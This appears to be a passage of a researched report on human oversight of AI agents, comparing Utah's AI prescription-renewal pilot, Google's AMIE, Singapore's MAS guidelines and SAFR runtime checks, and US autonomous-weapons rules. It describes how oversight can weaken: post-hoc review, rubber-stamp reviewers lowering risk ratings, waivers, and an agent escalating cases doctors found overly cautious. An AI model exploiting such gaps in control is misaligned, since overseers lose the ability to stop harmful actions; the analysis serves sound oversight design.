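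Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what assessors can examine. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The article also describes an earlier outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. Outside assessors, like the company's own staff, can therefore have more material than they can review closely.

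thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The September incident is a good example of what such a check could examine. Under the August rules, staff who could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false were supposed to pause the activity. The run continued for about two and a half hours, and the public knows this because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

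## How do hospitals, banks and armed forces keep people in control?

Hospitals, banks and armed forces work under licences, regulators and chains of command that existed long before AI agents, whereas AI companies largely choose their own safeguards and assessors. The three sectors differ in what they let a system do alone, who watches it, who can stop it, and how much anyone knows about the results.

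### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that closely resembles the invented hospital group's service. An agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients who request it. The pilot covers 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, JAMA Health Forum, 2026). State and federal law technically do not allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those restrictions and that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

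Patients first confirm they are in Utah. The agent then reviews their prescription history, asks clinical questions and looks for drug interactions and other warning signs. If it finds none, it sends the order directly to a pharmacy, typically for 30, 60 or 90 days (Medical Economics, 2026). It is meant to defer to a clinician when something is unusual or uncertain, and patients it does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor.

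The pilot excludes pain-management drugs, ADHD medicines and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. These exclusions partly address the worry that people with addictions might manipulate the system to get drugs, but do less to address the worry that the agent might miss a subtle symptom or interaction that a doctor would notice.

In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors check the agent's work less as the pilot goes on. They review renewals for the first 250 patients before the orders reach a pharmacy, and those for the next 1,000 patients after the decisions are made, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and Healthesystems. But Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics describe the first threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, after which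 the agent works alone in that class.

The two versions would provide very different evidence. If 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, the doctors would see only one or two renewals of each drug. With 250 renewals in every class, the doctors would have an 83% chance of catching at least one harmful error in a given class, if 1% of renewals contain one and the doctors catch 70% of them.

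The later reviews are closer to systemic oversight than to an approval gate, because they happen after the renewal. A doctor who finds a mistake three weeks later can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken three weeks of a 90-day supply.

Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can send any of them to a Doctronic physician. The state receives monthly reports. It has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, but only while the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. Utah's medical board has less power. TechTarget reports that the board asked for the pilot to be suspended, but it continued.

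The first five months' results, published in May, are percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly like this:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
| AI escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87, because the doctor found the escalation overly cautious |

If the doctors were right, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a doctor's attention, and the agent escalated 75% of them. The 65 it did not escalate matter most for the later stages, because nobody would hold those renewals back once the agent works alone. A blood test would probably show that many of them were harmless. But the hospital group handles 2,000 requests a day, so there would be about 130 such renewals daily.

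The doctors judged each case on the information the agent had collected. If the agent never asked about a medicine the patient buys without a prescription, the doctor and the agent might both approve an unsafe renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah's Office of AI Policy has started an independent review. The agreement rates don't show how many patients were harmed, which the state most needs to know before it lets the agent work without prior review.

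### A diagnostic system that leaves the advice to a doctor

Google tested a permanent approval gate for AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE could ask questions but could not give a patient individual medical advice. A primary care doctor reviewed each case after the conversation and decided which diagnosis and treatment to authorise. The researchers call this *asynchronous oversight* because the doctor did not have to be present during the conversation.

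The study randomised simulated consultations, modelled on a practical exam for medical students, among three groups: AMIE with its guardrails, primary care doctors, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human clinicians had to follow the same limit as AMIE. All three groups passed their cases to an overseeing doctor.

The overseeing doctors strongly preferred AMIE's consultations, which outperformed those of both human groups. AMIE also accurately followed the rule against giving individual advice. Overseeing it took doctors less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier research, although the two times come from separate studies.

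The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians. Doctors normally ask questions and give advice in the same conversation, and they rarely do it all by text. Working without being allowed to advise the patient was unfamiliar to them, whereas the researchers built this version of AMIE to work that way. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the division of labour than for AMIE being better than a doctor in an ordinary clinic.

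The doctors' preference is also weak evidence of how often they would catch a serious mistake. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a clearer display made people more confident in wrong answers. A well-organised case summary might do the same, especially if it leaves out a symptom. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in AMIE's summaries and counting how many the doctors correct.

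AMIE's arrangement is safer than the later stages in Utah in one respect, because a patient gets no diagnosis or treatment until the doctor acts. But it costs more, since every case needs a doctor. Unlike the tiers of AI agents that Kim and colleagues tested, it never lets software close a case by itself.

### Singapore's guidelines for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* describes four expectations. Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, with clear accountability. Institutions must control risks throughout an AI system's life, using measures that include testing, human oversight and monitoring. They remain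 accountable for AI that other companies supply, and they should match their controls to the risk.

If a bank cannot bring a supplier's AI within its accepted level of risk, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the AI. A bank that might have to replace a supplier needs to plan how it would manage without that supplier, so a similar rule would have helped the hospital group before the Friday update.

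Each bank also needs an inventory of its AI. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the inventory should include details such as the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable. Using AI to draft emails needs only basic rules, while using it for credit decisions and insurance underwriting needs closer scrutiny.

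MAS expects banks to have their inventories and risk assessments ready by October 2027, and rigorous testing, monitoring and human control by October 2028. This order makes sense because a bank cannot supervise agents it does not know it has. However, a bank could have a complete list of its agents a year before MAS expects it to show that people can control them.

A risk assessment has to consider a system's autonomy. In its draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed that banks rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. Hogan Lovells explains that reliance depended on both the AI's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. This makes sense if the oversight works, but a bank could add a reviewer who approves everything, give the system a lower risk rating and then apply weaker controls. Under the European Commission's draft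 guidelines, adding a person does not change a system's classification, which avoids this problem. A bank could also avoid it by lowering the rating only after testing the reviewer with planted errors.

MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

### Checking each action before it happens

In July 2026, Singapore's MAS published a separate framework specifically for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with banks and technology companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is a proposal. It is not regulatory guidance, and banks do not have to follow it.

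SAFR is based on the assumption that agents will act too fast for people to intervene. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how it works. The bank first sets an agent's mandate and stores its policies and limits in a repository of controls. When the agent proposes an action, software checks it against those controls before it is carried out. The software can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or put it under observation. It records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

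Suppose a company's agent is allowed to pay approved suppliers up to S$50,000 at a time. The software would execute a S$20,000 payment to a regular supplier. If the supplier's bank details had changed the day before, a common sign of fraud, the software would escalate the payment to an employee. It would deny a payment to a company under sanctions, whatever reason the agent gave. The bank might put a newly allowed type of payment under observation.

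SAFR's main strength is that the software must check each action before the action can go ahead. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to anything that could block an order. SAFR is weaker against actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, as in the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, unless the software also checks what the agent did earlier.

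Agents acting for many customers could together cause a related problem. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, warned in October that agents could move money faster and for smaller gains, which could affect banks' liquidity (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). If thousands of customers' agents moved money to get the same better interest rate in the same minute, the bank could lose deposits dangerously fast even though every transfer was within its mandate. Checks on individual payments would not reveal this, so the bank would also need to limit total withdrawals by agents or slow them down.

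Banks can stop their own agents, but they know much less about agents that customers bring. In The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, Chia says that a bank cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following instructions. Nobody has settled who is responsible when it makes a mistake. MAS therefore plans a "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank find out whom an agent represents, what it may do, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel, so customers wouldn't have to share their passwords.

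Companies have already used SAFR for routine payments, reviewing wealth management documents and drafting material for clients, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). MAS has released open-source software that implements the framework and will test agents that make payments and manage companies' cash. These uses suggest that the framework is practical, but they do not show how many wrong payments it stops or how well employees judge the cases it escalates.

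### US rules for autonomous weapons

In the US armed forces, much of the oversight comes before anyone uses a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

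The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, interprets the human judgement required by the directive as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An operator could therefore satisfy the directive without controlling the weapon by hand, by choosing the area and time and letting the weapon find its targets there. The weapon is supposed to stay within those limits. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing.

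Weapons covered by the directive's senior review need two approvals in addition to the standard weapons review. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces receive it, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The early review lets officials reject a weapon before the department has spent years and a great deal of money on it.

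The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for an "urgent military need". Some defensive weapons that operators supervise are exempt from the review, including those that protect a crewed ship or a base from incoming missiles. They are exempt because a missile may arrive before anyone could approve each shot. The waiver is more worrying, since officials are most likely to use it when they are in a hurry and have tested the weapon least.

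Little is known about how well the senior review works. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that apparently no weapon had ever had to go through it. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or officials had granted waivers.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The approvals described here are from the 2023 version, and a newer one may change them.

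Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, asking how the department would reduce the risks that a rapid revision could shorten testing and make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they could also give officials regular chances to remove a safeguard that has slowed down a popular programme.

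### Who judges the individual strike?

In 2019, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the last person to act before the weapon fires. Armed forces spread control over a long targeting process. Commanders set the objectives, and their staff identify and check possible targets. Analysts estimate the harm to civilians, and lawyers advise on whether an attack would be legal. Planners then choose the weapon and the timing, a crew carries out the attack, and others assess the result.

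A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, on coordinates that someone else supplied, may have little say in the choice of target and may never see what the bomb hits. A human in the cockpit therefore does not necessarily have much control. Ekelhof argues that judging whether people control a weapon requires examining the whole targeting process. This fits the broader idea of meaningful human control, which does not require a person to be close to the action.

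The objection is that everyone in the process might do their job properly while nobody judges the particular strike. The campaign group Article 36 has asked for meaningful human control over *individual attacks* for this reason. Suppose analysts establish on Monday that a warehouse holds only weapons, and lawyers approve an attack. By Thursday, 40 families are sheltering inside. The approval was sound when it was given, but it no longer justifies the attack. The law of war also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, but this duty has little effect if nobody can find out.

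Both arguments are partly right, and how much weight each deserves depends on how quickly the facts about a target can change. A bridge identified on Monday will almost certainly still be a bridge on Thursday, so control earlier in the process may be enough. A lorry could carry soldiers in the morning and refugees in the afternoon. For such a target, someone with the authority to call off the attack needs to check again shortly beforehand, using recent information and not just the coordinates.

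If people exercise control throughout the process, as Ekelhof argues, software that proposes targets or matches them to weapons can weaken that control before any weapon is involved, which makes regulation harder. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, and for updating the definition of an autonomous weapon to match. Otherwise, officials might review a drone carefully but pay much less attention to the software that chose its target.

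### What the United States and China put in writing

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. The two presidents had met in Shenzhen the day before (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who launches an operation in which drones then choose hundreds of targets by themselves would meet the second rule but might not meet the first. Neither version defines "involved", so a government could count anyone in the targeting process as the human involved.

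Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, gave a more general account. It reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

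An earlier commitment was narrower but clearer. According to a November 2024 White House statement, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not prove that either country complies, but other governments can quote it and ask what has been done. It is much harder to hold anyone to the 2026 agreement. Compliance would be difficult to verify even with a written text, because a drone that waits for an operator can look exactly like one that doesn't.

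### What other agents could borrow

The fields differ in how much time people have, whether they can undo a mistake, and what the person in charge risks personally:

| Decision | Time to react | Can people undo it? | Professional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Usually hours or days | Until the patient takes the medicine | Doctors and pharmacists can lose their licences |
| Authorising AMIE's advice | As long as the doctor needs, unless the case is urgent | Before the patient acts on it | The doctor answers for the advice |
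| Making a bank payment | Often less than a second, unless the bank holds it | Sometimes, if the money has not moved on | Falls mostly on the bank and its senior managers |
| Attacking a planned target | Hours or days of planning, but little time at the end | No | Commanders and crews answer under military law and the law of war |
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds | No | The same, but the main decisions come beforehand |

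The time available for a decision has the greatest influence on where in the process a person can usefully oversee it. AMIE's approval gate suits any work that can wait, such as drafting legal advice or deciding on benefits, but not missile defence or a driverless car's emergency braking.

Extra care with an action that nobody can undo may mean choosing a target that cannot change quickly, or forbidding the action altogether, as Utah did with renewals of pain-management drugs. It does not always require another approval at the last moment.

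Professional duty is the hardest part to copy in other workplaces. A pharmacist has a licence, a professional body and a recognised right to refuse, which make it easier to stop a dangerous prescription renewal despite pressure from a manager. An employee who approves an agent's refunds has none of these. The employer can provide some of that protection by giving the employee written authority to stop the agent and promising not to punish reasonable stops that prove unnecessary. Professional duty can weaken even in medicine. Utah, for example, has agreed not to enforce some of its professional rules against Doctronic.

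SAFR's check before each action should carry over most easily. It does not depend on a profession, and it works at any speed if someone can write down the limits. A pharmacy could also adopt the idea behind "know your agent" and reject any order outside the prescription agent's stated authority. That way, a second organisation would enforce the limit even if the hospital's own check failed.

Utah's staged reviews would also work elsewhere, as long as the deployer does not reduce the checks just because it has reached a certain number of cases. Reviewers should not all work for the company that built the agent.

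The hospital group could borrow the two approvals from the armed forces. The medical director, the chief pharmacist and the head of IT might have to agree before the group buys an agent, and again before the agent reaches patients. The group should leave out the waiver, or at least make it expire after a few days. A hospital that urgently needs to renew prescriptions can bring in more pharmacists instead, and an untested agent would have the fewest people watching it during a staff shortage.
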